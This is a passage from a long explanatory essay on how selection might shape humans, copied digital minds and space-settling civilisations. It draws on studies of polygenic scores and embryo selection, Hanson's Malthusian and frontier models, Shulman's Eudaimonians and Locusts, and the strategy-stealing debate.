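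The pattern is similar in Britain. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, tested 33 scores on 409,629 people and found selection on 23 of the scores. Scores that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children. The effects were strongest among people with low incomes and little education, and tended to reverse among women who had their first child later.

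Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this by the cost of a parent's time. If a child takes up 1,000 hours of potential work, a parent who earns $15 an hour gives up $15,000, and one who earns $60 an hour gives up $60,000. A higher wage therefore makes a child easier to afford but also increases the income lost by having one. In their model, the lost income matters more at low incomes, while the two effects roughly balance at high incomes. Genes that help people earn more therefore become rarer mainly through their effect on poorer parents.

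Evidence for the economic theory is weaker in the United States. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (Hugh-Jones and Edwards, 2024) found selection against scores linked to more education in all three generations, but only partial support for the theory. Stewart-Williams's *Natural Selection in Modern Humans* quotes a passage that gives the study's estimate as a loss of 0.6 IQ points per generation, compared with 0.9 every 30 years in Iceland.

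People's behaviour can also move in the opposite direction to selection. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection favoured having a first child early, most strongly among the least educated, yet first births came later over time. Selection on education also ran in opposite directions in men and women. Predictions about which human traits will spread therefore need to specify the society as well as the genes.

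### Choosing the best of several embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have more than one embryo to choose from. If a clinic calculates a polygenic score for each and transfers the highest, the expected gain is

gain = *E*(*n*) × *d* × *b*

Here *E*(*n*) is how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos typically scores above the average, *d* is the standard deviation of scores among one couple's embryos, and *b* is the effect on the trait of one extra unit of score. If partners do not resemble each other genetically, half the genetic variance lies within families, so *d* is the population's standard deviation times the square root of one half, or about 0.71.

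In Iceland, each unit of Kong and colleagues' score was associated with 3.8 extra IQ points. With ten embryos, *E*(*n*) is 1.54 and the gain is 1.54 × 0.71 × 3.8, or about 4 points. This probably overstates the real gain, because people with high scores tend to have parents with high scores, who may also provide more books, money and help with homework. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so none would have this advantage over the others.

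Comparing siblings removes most of this problem. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* used non-identical twins, who are also the same age. According to RiotIQ, the scores lose about half their predictive power when researchers compare siblings. The last column below assumes that the effect of each unit also halves.

| Embryos | Gain in score (standard deviations) | Gain in IQ, effect as in population | Gain in IQ, effect halved |
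|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 6.7 | 3.4 |

Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds less than going from 2 to 10. Improving the score helps more, since one that explained four times as much of the variation would double every gain in the last two columns. The table also assumes that every embryo could become a healthy baby, but many fail to implant. Parents who select for several traits gain less on each. If they give equal weight to two unrelated traits, they get about 71% of the gain on each that they would get by selecting for it alone.

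These effects are small for a child but very large compared with those of natural selection. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by 1.09 standard deviations. The decline in Iceland, at 0.010 standard deviations a decade, would take more than a thousand years to undo that gain. If 3% of parents in each generation chose embryos this way, they would roughly cancel the decline in the population's average score.

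### The technology in 2025

Several American companies were selling polygenic embryo screening by 2025. Nucleus Genomics charged about $6,000 to compare a couple's embryos, while Herasight, which also predicted IQ, charged up to $50,000. Evidence for disease scores was growing. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025) tested scores developed in 1.5 million people, partly by comparing members of the same family. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, was on the team.

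Parents who screen embryos can choose only among the combinations of their genes that those embryos carry. Heritable gene editing would change the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and later generations could inherit the change. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and later went to prison. In May 2025, three scientific and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. The same year, a start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to research whether embryo editing could be safe. Even if it were safe, editing a few genetic variants would do little to change traits such as intelligence, which depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects.

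Eggs grown from ordinary body cells would end the shortage of embryos. Japanese researchers have bred mice from such eggs, including eggs derived from male cells. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs by moving the nuclei of skin cells into donor eggs. After fertilisation, about 9% developed for six days, and those had abnormal chromosomes.

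If laboratories could also grow eggs and sperm from embryos, they could breed several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. In a 2014 paper, Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five generations might raise IQ by up to 65 points. They assumed genetic scores that captured all the common variants affecting intelligence, and today's scores fall far short of that.

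Artificial wombs cannot yet replace a whole pregnancy. In 2017, a team in Philadelphia reported keeping premature lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks. The method could one day help very premature babies, but it replaces only the end of a pregnancy.

### What engineering changes about selection

Choosing an embryo changes which child parents have, but not necessarily how many children they have. A gene for a fatal childhood disease can disappear from a family without a child dying from it, because the parents chose an embryo that lacked the gene. Choice can also preserve genes that natural selection would remove. A man with an inherited form of infertility can have sons by IVF, who may inherit it.

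Parents are much like the dog breeders in Boudry and Friederich's comparison, since they decide which traits continue. But a breeder usually pursues one aim over many generations, while each couple chooses for its own child and may reject the preferences of earlier couples. Parents also have little reason to choose the traits that would give them the most descendants. They are likely to want health, intelligence or good looks, whether or not these lead to large families.

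A chosen trait might therefore fail to spread on its own. If edited people are healthier but have the same number of surviving children as everyone else, the edited genes stay as common as they were. Selection could even work against the trait. In the Icelandic data, a woman whose score was 1.09 standard deviations higher would have about 0.09 fewer children, or 3% below the average of 2.84. This estimate comes from comparisons across the population, so it may overstate the effect of choosing an embryo. If it held for chosen embryos, the effect of each generation's choices would fade slowly unless later parents made the same choices.

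The number of families who choose a trait can outweigh such differences. If the price fell and screening became routine, a trait could go from 1% of births to half of them within a generation, even if its carriers had slightly smaller families than average. Its spread would depend on fashion, cost and law, and parents could stop choosing it just as quickly. Natural selection would matter more for a group that chose embryos for a strong wish to have children, or for traits that made its children less likely to leave. Either choice would raise one of the two numbers in Arenberg and colleagues' condition.

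Artificial wombs would remove the limit that pregnancy places on the number of children a woman can have. Few women come near that limit, so the effect on average fertility might be small at first. But a person who wanted a thousand children could have them. If every descendant did the same, that person would have a billion great-grandchildren.

The cost of raising children would end this quickly. At $300,000 per child, the first thousand children would cost $300 million, which a billionaire could afford. The million grandchildren would cost $300 billion, and the billion great-grandchildren $300 trillion, more than twice what the world economy produces in a year. A government could pay for many births, but it would have to raise the money from people already working.

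Cloning would make inheritance more exact. A person with an unusually strong wish for children normally passes on only half their genes, mixed with a partner's, so their children tend to be closer to the average. A clone would inherit every gene. But identical twins are already clones of each other, and they do not always have the same number of children. If the heritability of family size is between 0.2 and 0.4, most of the variation is not genetic. So a lineage of human clones would reproduce its founder's attitudes much less reliably than copies of an emulation would.

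### Is this Malthusian while incomes rise?

Selection for wanting children can continue even in a rich country whose population is falling, because it depends on how many children some people have relative to others. *Economic dynamics with differential fertility* (2025) shows that multiplying everyone's fertility by the same number changes the size of the population but not how its mix of types evolves. If one type has twice as many children as another, its share of the population grows by the same amount whether the two types average four and two children per family or two and one.

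In a Malthusian population, by contrast, income determines who can afford to reproduce. Pre-industrial England fits this description better than any rich country does now. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* cites about 15,000 wills showing that the wealthiest men left nearly twice as many children as the poorest. Traits that helped people earn could therefore spread, as in Galor and Moav's theory. The relationship between wealth and number of children later reversed in much of the world, and the genetic studies from Iceland, Britain and the United States find selection against variants linked to education. If lenders copied digital minds for profit, selection among those minds would resemble the old English pattern, because the size of a lineage would depend on its earnings.

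Humans could return to that pattern if fertility rose far enough for population to outgrow output. With output growing by 3% a year and generations of 30 years, women would need to have more than five children each. If fertility started at 1.6 children per woman and selection raised it by 0.2 a generation, reaching that level would take about 18 generations, or more than 500 years. With output growing by only 1% a year, about 2.8 children per woman would be enough, which would take about 180 years. If fertility rose by only 0.06 a generation, as the resemblance between parents and children suggests, reaching 2.8 would take about 600 years.

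A fast-growing group can run short of a particular resource much sooner. Amish families in Pennsylvania have found farmland too scarce and expensive for all their children. Many have moved to other states or taken up trades such as carpentry, and they sell much of what they make to customers outside the community. They can keep having large families without falling to subsistence partly because most people around them have few children.

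## How long selection would take

Even on generous assumptions, human fertility would take centuries to push incomes back down to subsistence. Minds that copied themselves once a week would go through as many generations in five months as humans do in 600 years, so selection that takes millennia in humans could take only years among them.

### The formula for a favoured type

The calculation uses odds, the number of individuals of one type divided by the number of all the others. A type that makes up 1% of a population has odds of 1 to 99. If its selection advantage is *s* per generation, the natural logarithm of its odds rises by *s* each generation:

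ln(odds after *t* generations) = ln(starting odds) + *st*

The formula applies to more than minds and people. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses it to predict how one cell line will fare against another, given their growth rates.

Suppose *s* is 5%, so each member of the favoured type leaves about 1.05 successors for every one a rival leaves. If the type starts as one in a million, the natural logarithm of its odds is −13.8. When it makes up 99% of the population, the logarithm is 4.6. The difference is 18.4, so at 0.05 per generation the rise takes about 370 generations.

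| Share of population | Generations | Humans, 28-year generations | Copies made weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 184 | 5,200 years | 3.5 years |
| 50% | 276 | 7,700 years | 5.3 years |
| 99% | 368 | 10,300 years | 7.1 years |

The type spends half of this time below 1% of the population, where hardly anyone might notice it.

The next table shows how many generations a type needs to reach 99% from different starting shares.

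| Starting share | *s* = 1% | *s* = 5% | *s* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,841 | 368 | 37 |
| One in a thousand | 1,150 | 230 | 23 |
| One in ten | 679 | 136 | 14 |

Multiplying *s* by ten cuts the time to a tenth. The starting share matters much less. With *s* at 5%, a type that starts out a thousand times more common needs only about 140 fewer generations.

Selection for large families can be much faster than in the worked case because it starts from differences that are already common. In the simplified version of Kolk and colleagues' model, a fifth of women start out with the larger families and *s* is about 51%, so the high-fertility type becomes the majority in only three generations. A new instinct that begins with one person has to spread much further to reach a majority.

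The formula assumes that offspring always inherit the type, which is nearly true of copies but not of human attitudes to family size. It also leaves out luck. If numbers of offspring vary at random in a population of steady size, a single individual with a 5% advantage has only about a one in ten chance of founding a line that lasts. The owner of a digital mind could improve that chance by keeping a saved copy.

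In *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, Chevin (2010) warns against the common practice among biologists of measuring *s* by dividing one growth rate by another. If one pair of types grows at 3% and 2% a year and another pair at 30% and 29%, the ratio is much larger for the first pair, but the faster type gains on the slower one equally quickly in both. A boom that raises every type's growth rate by the same amount therefore doesn't change the speed of selection.

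Chevin also shows that *s* can change as a population fills its environment. If two types differ only in how fast they multiply, and the environment can support equally many of either, the faster type's advantage falls to zero as the last places fill up. A mind that only copied itself faster might therefore stop gaining once all the hardware was in use, unless places kept falling vacant. A mind that could live on less would keep gaining, because it could still pay for a copy when its rivals could not.

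### Choice by lenders and employers

When lenders decide whom to copy, *s* can be far higher than a few per cent. Suppose that in each round they finance ten times as many copies per running worker of the favoured type as of any other type. Then *s* is ln 10, or about 2.3, and the favoured type goes from one in a million to 99% in eight rounds. With weekly copying, this takes two months instead of seven years. If lenders finance only the favoured type and can replace every worker, it takes one round.

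Finding the one suitable mind in a million would then be the slow part, since it takes interviews and trials. Even automatic replacement can be quick in a small population. In one of Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, with only 20 AI agents, one founder's descendants usually took over within 25 rounds, although luck has a large effect among so few agents.

### Selection in a changing world

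A type takes over only if its advantage lasts. If *s* is 5% for 100 generations and then −5% for the next 100, the logarithm of the odds rises by five and then falls by five, so the type ends up as common as it was at the start.

Human genes show many signs of such interruptions. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, tracked gene variants in 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over 18,000 years. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly favoured one variant over another, with a median *s* of 0.86%. In their model, the log odds of the favoured variant rise by *s* every two generations, or 58 years. A variant with the median advantage would need about 120,000 years to rise from a frequency of one in a million to 99%.

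Conditions rarely stay the same for that long. One variant, which makes people with two copies very vulnerable to tuberculosis, rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. Akbari and colleagues suggest it fell because different diseases had become common. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* finds that selection for a variant that lets European adults digest milk was strong until about 100 generations ago, then faded.

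If selection had stayed constant, many variants would by now be universal in one population and absent from another, but geneticists have found only a few. Akbari and colleagues conclude from the ages of the favoured variants that the strength of selection must have changed for about two thirds of them. They also propose that rapid changes in how people lived made selection stronger. A new way of life can therefore interrupt the spread of one variant and start the spread of another.

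Selection can still move the average of a trait without making any one variant universal. The average genetic score for variants that now predict more schooling rose by 0.63 standard deviations over 10,000 years, mostly before 2,000 years ago. In Iceland, the average fell by 0.010 standard deviations a decade over the last century, about 16 times as fast as the average rate of that rise. The decline cannot have gone on for long, and it may not continue for long.

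In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi makes a similar argument about institutions and practices. When technology changes quickly, practices that help at one stage lose their advantage before everyone has adopted them. Generals, for example, are criticized for fighting the last war because warfare changes. Assadi concludes that the apparent weakness of selection today is a poor guide to the future. If technology eventually stopped changing, the practices best suited to it would have time to take over, and they might then last indefinitely.

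Hanson thinks copying could let selection catch up even while the world is still changing. Suppose conditions stay the same for 50 years and then change completely. Humans have fewer than two generations in that time, so a type with a 5% advantage per generation grows by only about 9% relative to other types. Digital minds copied weekly would go through about 2,600 generations, seven times as many as the type needs to grow from one in a million to 99% of the population. The world would have to change about 1,500 times as fast to limit selection among these copies as much as it does among humans.

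Fast change also offers less protection against traits that are useful almost everywhere. A talent for one kind of legal work may lose its value when the law changes, but willingness to work for little pay would help a copy in nearly any trade. Farming gave a similarly lasting advantage. Assadi describes how farmers displaced foragers over thousands of years because farmland fed more people, though early farmers were less healthy. Tools and customs changed a great deal in that time, but farmers kept their advantage in numbers.

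Culture can adapt people to new conditions when their genes cannot. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compares 573 measured rates of cultural change with 283 rates of biological change and finds that culture changes faster per generation. Hanson expects ideas picked up from others to redirect selection less among uploads, because a copy starts with all of its original's values. But a copy can change its mind, so whether this holds depends on how long each copy runs before its operator replaces it.

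### How long an emulation era might last

In 1994 Hanson expected the era of emulations to end when engineers could build human-level AI on hardware that cost no more than an emulation's, or when they understood brains well enough to redesign them, merge copies or split off parts of minds. He did not say how long that would take. He has since forecast that the economy would double every month or so and that the era might last only a year or two. He also forecast that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so it would experience the era as lasting one or two thousand years.

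The result of the worked case depends heavily on which of these clocks sets the pace of copying. If each generation takes a calendar week, the two-year era allows only 104 generations, and a type that starts at one in a million reaches only about one in 5,500. If each generation takes a week of the emulations' own time, about ten minutes of calendar time, the type reaches 99% of the population in less than three calendar days.

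Factories and construction would probably follow the slower clock, because robots and building materials do not speed up when minds do. Replacing one worker with another on existing hardware could follow the faster one. If lenders preferred one type by ten to one, selection would finish in eight weeks even on the slower clock. Deliberate choice would therefore have time to transform the population in a short era, but small differences in how fast lineages grow perhaps would not.

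If redesign ended the emulation era early, the era's winners would lose their advantage as workers but could keep their wealth and influence. Assadi points out that competition can change what the most powerful actors want. Even if they later stop competing and choose their future deliberately, they choose by the values competition has given them. The most powerful lineages when redesign becomes possible might decide what the next minds are like. If designed AI takes over most work before anyone emulates a human, there may be no emulation era, and the people and firms that own the AI would make those decisions.

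### When scarcity must return

Simple arithmetic shows how soon steady population growth would outrun even the settlement of space at light speed, as Bostrom expects. A civilisation that expanded at the speed of light in all directions would, after *t* years, occupy a sphere with a radius of *t* light years. If matter were spread evenly, its resources would be proportional to *t*³, and they would grow at a yearly rate of

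3*t*² ÷ *t*³ = 3/*t*

Resources grow at an annual rate of 3% in year 100, 0.3% in year 1,000 and 0.03% in year 10,000. A population that grows by 1% a year therefore grows faster than its resources after year 300. Between years 1,000 and 2,000, resources grow eightfold and the population grows about 21,000-fold.

Slower population growth only delays the result. At 0.1% a year, resources per person keep rising until year 3,000, but by about year 6,700 they have fallen below their year-1,000 level. A 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: overpopulation - more*, applies the same reasoning to the growth rate of its day and expresses doubt that resources billions of light years away could support it for the next 10,000 years. After 10,000 years of growth at 1% a year, today's population would reach about 10^53. Our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, or roughly 10^17 per person, while a human body contains more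 than 10^27.

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) objects that reproduction cannot stay exponential, because every individual takes up space. On a flat surface, a population can grow at most in proportion to the square of time, however many offspring each member could have. This is correct, but the population still faces scarcity. Its growth slows because most would-be parents have no room for offspring, which is the kind of check Malthus had in mind.

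Digital minds would reach their limits much sooner. If the number of copies of a single mind doubled every week, the copies would outnumber the atoms in the galaxy after 233 weeks, or about four and a half years. They would run out of chips and electricity long before then, so the onset of scarcity depends on how fast factories can expand and hardly at all on the size of the universe.

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson calculates that if total income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, which seems impossible with the matter available. The same problem would arise far earlier, since income would be 10^70 times today's level after about 23,000 years. Hanson argues that once income stops growing, any group that keeps having large families, such as the Hutterites, will bring average income down to near subsistence unless a strong central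 power prevents it. He still expects most people in that world to be basically happy.

The essay's title refers to the dreamtime of Aboriginal Australian belief, in which events establish the values and laws of later society. Hanson thinks distant descendants will see the present similarly, as a short period when people were rich enough to survive acting on false beliefs and had far fewer children than they could afford. In his view, poverty keeps behaviour close to whatever helps people survive and reproduce both before and after this period.

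Income depends on more than the quantity of matter, since a good song need not contain more atoms than a bad one. Hanson answers that important discoveries will also become rare. A commenter on Econlib (2009) asked how anyone could know that the number of atoms in the universe is finite, but the limit set by the speed of light would apply even in an infinite universe.

Others accept the logic but dispute the premises. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, the historian Bret Devereaux grants that Malthus's conclusion must follow if population grows exponentially, resources grow only linearly and time is unlimited, but he questions each of these assumptions. In the online magazine Cato Unbound, Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley describe the present as an age of "superabundance", in which material abundance grows faster than population. These replies are strong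 for ordinary humans, because the arithmetic allows thousands more years of rising income, but much weaker for minds whose numbers can double in a week.

Populations might also stop growing by choice. Giorgos Kallis, in Cato Unbound's *Why Malthus's Gospel of Growth Was, and Still Is, Wrong* (2021), argues that people often limit what they want without suffering for it. Vallstrom adds that extra resources improve life less and less, so advanced societies may see no point in settling whole galaxies. He also says that animals generally do not reproduce as fast as they could. But if even one group in a million keeps growing and passes on its wish to grow, the worked case applies to that group, and restraint by the others leaves it more room.

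A reader of Hanson's essay replied that whoever is in charge would restrict reproduction wherever it caused problems, so some regions would be crowded and others would have few people who want to multiply. Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* gives six ways to avoid subsistence as the start of a list, and warns against calling any distant outcome inevitable just because nobody has thought of another exception.

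Caplan replies on Econlib that people with small families, like Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, could become a tiny share of the population without falling in number. If they also keep their property, their descendants could stay rich even if the average income fell to subsistence, as Hanson forecasts.

Hanson returned to the essay 15 years later, in *dreamtime drift* (2024). He still thought weak selection had made modern behaviour less adaptive, but said he had missed how fast cultures were changing from within. He had also given little thought to how hard and painful a return to strong selection might be.

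## Competition to settle space

Light speed limits how much a growing civilisation can reach, and rival settlers must compete for what lies within that limit. If nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, it goes to whoever gets there first, and the fastest settlers end up at the outer edge. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled how such a race would shape the settlers, mainly to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. He also offers the model as a way to think about our distant descendants.

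### How the frontier moves

In the model, a craft that Hanson calls a seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and builds a colony. The colony grows for a while, then launches its own seeds, most of which break down or hit something on the way. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later and less technical account, Hanson suggests that a seed might be as small as a pollen grain or as large as a battleship, and that it might carry a single mind or the information needed to build trillions.

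The number of successors a colony can expect is its growth factor:

growth factor = resources at launch ÷ (cost per seed × seeds launched per survivor)

Suppose a colony has 6 million units of resources left after building its launcher, each seed takes 3 units to make and launch, and one seed in a million survives. The colony can launch 2 million seeds, so its growth factor is 2.

A growth factor of 2 cannot last at the very edge of the settled region. The colony could launch a little earlier or aim a little further, and expect one successor further ahead instead of two. The descendants of colonies that did this would pull in front and become the new edge. The frontier therefore settles at the highest average speed at which each colony still replaces itself. In symbols, with *x* the distance between one colony and the next, *T* the time between their foundings and *G* the growth factor, frontier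 colonists choose whatever gives

the largest *x*/*T* for which *G* ≥ 1

Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light, nine in ten fail every 10 light years, and braking takes no time. A colony needs 40 years to build a launcher and ten seeds. It then grows rapidly until its best resources run low. Each row of the table shows the distance at which one seed is likely to survive.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Light years to next colony | Years in flight | Average speed (share of light speed) |
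|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 17% |
| 60 | 1,000 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 100 | 1 million | 60 | 120 | 27% |
| 200 | 100 million | 80 | 160 | 22% |

Of these options, a launch after 100 years moves the frontier fastest. Colonies that launch earlier stop too often, and those that launch later spend too long waiting for slow growth. Hanson shows more generally that if seeds fail at a constant rate per light year, frontier colonies launch only once their growth has begun to slow. If the first settlers followed the same rule, they would not leave our solar system in earnest until growth here slowed.

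### What the frontier selects for

In the example, a million seeds leave each colony, and on average one of them founds a new colony. Hanson compares this with plants, which scatter thousands of seeds for every one that grows up to scatter its own.

With losses this high, a colony would benefit greatly from tougher seeds. Halving the failure rate per light year reduces the number of seeds it needs to its square root, in this case from a million to a thousand, so it would spend up to 1,000 times as much on each tougher seed. It would put its remaining resources into speed and rapid growth. Frontier colonists would spend little on luxuries and would not care what condition they left a star system in. Hanson thinks they might still find value and happiness in their lives, as most people living at subsistence have.

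As in the models of preference selection, they would tolerate separate risks to each seed better than the risk of a disaster that could hit a whole region. They would wait any length of time for an investment whose returns kept pace with the frontier, but would put less value on returns that arrived behind it.

Bad luck would make most lineages fall behind the frontier, into regions where others have already taken the best systems. Colonists who had inherited the priorities of those at the frontier would keep trying to catch up, even with little chance of success, instead of settling down. Few would remain behind, among debris and resources that take too long to exploit. Hanson compares this result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

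Hanson's later account is very different. A lineage can stay competitive even if a few of its members occasionally stop advancing with the frontier, and those few could fill the empty region behind it fairly quickly. Selection acts only weakly against this behaviour, so those who stay behind could have almost any values. Most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the frontier, so the harsh conditions at the edge might apply to only a small part of settled space.

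The 1998 paper also allows for slower waves of settlers with different values, who could use what the first wave ignored. A wave that starts from the same place and travels at 79% of the first wave's speed reaches about half the volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

Hanson's results depend on four main assumptions:

- Nobody can enforce claims to empty systems, which would be especially hard against seeds travelling at a large fraction of light speed.
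- Settlers' values vary enough, and colonies are independent enough to act on them and pass them on.
- The race lasts for enough generations that the fastest strategies take over the frontier.
- Technology has stopped improving and is available to everyone.

The model also treats empty space as uniform and, in its basic form, all oases as identical. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that the later account's assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. An agreement made before departure could undermine this claim by limiting how much settlers' values vary.

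### The cost of wanting happy lives

In 2012, Carl Shulman asked how much such a race would disadvantage settlers who wanted something besides expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to spread at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

Shulman concludes that the two would be almost equally competitive, because the Eudaimonians could postpone the happy lives until the race was over. Their probes would need to carry only some extra instructions. Any probe must carry an AI system, astronomical records and extensive technical information. The instructions might add one part in a billion to this data, and the data would make up only a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman therefore guesses that the Eudaimonians would travel slower by about one part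 in a trillion. After the Locusts had gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a delay of less than four days, which would matter far less than meteorites and uneven distances between stars.

In an endless universe with resources everywhere, even this penalty would eventually decide the race. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race can cover only billions of light years.

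The result depends on the Eudaimonians' patience. If they devoted enough resources to happiness along the way to slow their travel by 1%, they would be 100 million light years behind when the Locusts had traveled 10 billion. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents fall behind for a similar reason.

One reader objected that waiting so long would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Error-correcting codes could also preserve the instructions far more accurately than living things preserve their genes. This answer is good if the probes keep their original goals, but weaker if they have to redesign themselves to solve new problems.

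Another reader worried that the probes might be conscious and that each one that failed might suffer. Shulman answered that engines, fuel and shielding leave a probe little room for computation, so the later happy lives would far outweigh any suffering in flight.

The Eudaimonians would still waste some resources early on, burning them whenever this won enough additional territory. As unclaimed galaxies ran out, they would gain less by doing this, and they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached.

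### The strategy-stealing assumption

Shulman's reasoning relies on what AI researchers now call the strategy-stealing assumption. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent strategy. The humans would gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", which they could use for whatever goals they later chose. The name comes from a type of proof in game theory.

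Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a utilitarian competing against a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually use them for.

Christiano meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objects that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid and cannot copy strategies too complex for them to understand. Christiano accepts a related problem, that people may hand their resources to an AI system with the wrong goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

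Carlsmith's argument concerns values that give their holders an advantage, and it applies even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want. Carlsmith also uses the name "locusts" for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a galaxy, they might burn it to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would refuse, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. A civilisation that wanted happy lives could keep up by burning galaxies too, but it would have nothing left to build those lives with.

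Shulman estimates that carrying good intentions would put a probe at almost no disadvantage. Carlsmith is concerned with a different and possibly much larger disadvantage, the speed that settlers give up when they refuse to burn resources they hope to use later.

Carlsmith lists other possible disadvantages for agents with good values. They may refuse to lie or cause suffering, may have fragile biological humans to protect, and may stop to reflect while others rush ahead. They may also spend more on making sure their successors share their values.

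Carlsmith admits that picking the rival values after the fact is a little unfair, since for almost any set of values, one can imagine another that would have an advantage over it. Real competition might never produce a pure locust, but he expects selection to push in that direction, because agents that come to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage each time.

### Races that nobody wants

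Competition can also waste resources when no competitor wants the waste. In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does, though both would prefer smaller arsenals. Such competitors could all benefit from a treaty, whereas pure locusts have no reason to sign one.

Wei Dai gives a simple model of such a race in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what they own, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to how much each has burned. If each responds optimally to the other, each burns half of what they own and wins half of the second galaxy, ending up with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy equally, each would have had the equivalent of a whole galaxy.

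If one player is instead a locust that cares only about its share of the second galaxy, it burns everything it owns. The ordinary player's best reply is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins 29% of the second galaxy and leaves them with 0.59 of a galaxy in total. Burning everything would leave them with only half a galaxy. The locust wins 0.71 of a galaxy, so it starts the next race with more than the ordinary player.

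A locust that planned ahead might still accept a treaty, since a whole galaxy would help it more in the next race than 0.71 of one. Nobody can bargain with locusts that value fast consumption for its own sake or care only about winning the current race. A rival that only wants to end up with as much territory as possible may be open to a deal.

In another of Wei Dai's examples, a player gains from being more willing than their rival to risk disaster. A cautious player values their own victory at 3, the other's victory at 2, and both being ruined at 0. A reckless player values their own victory at 3 and any other outcome at 0. The cautious player moves first. Each player can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives whoever presses it a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruining both. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

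The reckless player would press the button, since a 60% chance of victory is better than 50%. For the cautious player, pressing first is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and surrendering is worth 2. The cautious player therefore surrenders, and the reckless player wins everything without pressing. The cautious player cannot use the same strategy, because they would rather lose than run the risk.

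### Can settlers defend what they hold?

If settlers can defend their systems with few resources, locusts can take only unclaimed ones. Hanson later assumed that sending an invasion force between stars would take more resources than the captured system was worth, even for very patient invaders. Long-range weapons might still destroy a system without capturing it.

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) gives a different reason to expect settlers to be safe. They could threaten to destroy their own resources before an invader could take them, so that the invader would lose whatever it had spent on the attack. This threat should deter a rival who wants the resources intact, but not locusts that only want everything burnt.

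One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and concludes that leaving locusts unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. The 20% figure follows if locusts would destroy almost all of that value when attack has the advantage and almost none otherwise. Carlsmith often hears people say confidently that defence would win in space, but he remains doubtful.

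Further comments on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* give arguments for both defenders and attackers having the advantage. Whoever arrives first could defend a system with a small part of its resources, because attackers have to cross great distances. But the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they could not dodge. Attackers might also be able to set off chain reactions, such as by making stars explode. The worst possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. The commenter who favours defence puts the chance that anyone could cause it at around 40%, but counts it separately from ordinary combat because nobody would gain resources from it.

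Strong defences would also protect bad rulers. Another commenter points out that if one settled system caused enormous suffering, its neighbours could not fight a war to stop it. Even strong defences do not prevent a wasteful race for unsettled systems.

### How much speed can waste buy?

The strongest limit on that race is light speed. A probe travelling at 99.5% of light speed cannot go another 1% faster, however many resources its makers use. Sandberg calculates how speed depends on the resources used, assuming that settlers can turn matter into energy with perfect efficiency. The delays in the table follow from those speeds.

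| Mass used per kilogram of probe (including the probe) | Speed (share of light speed) | Delay behind light over 1 million light years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 86.6% | about 155,000 years |
| 10 kg | 99.5% | about 5,000 years |
| 100 kg | 99.995% | about 50 years |

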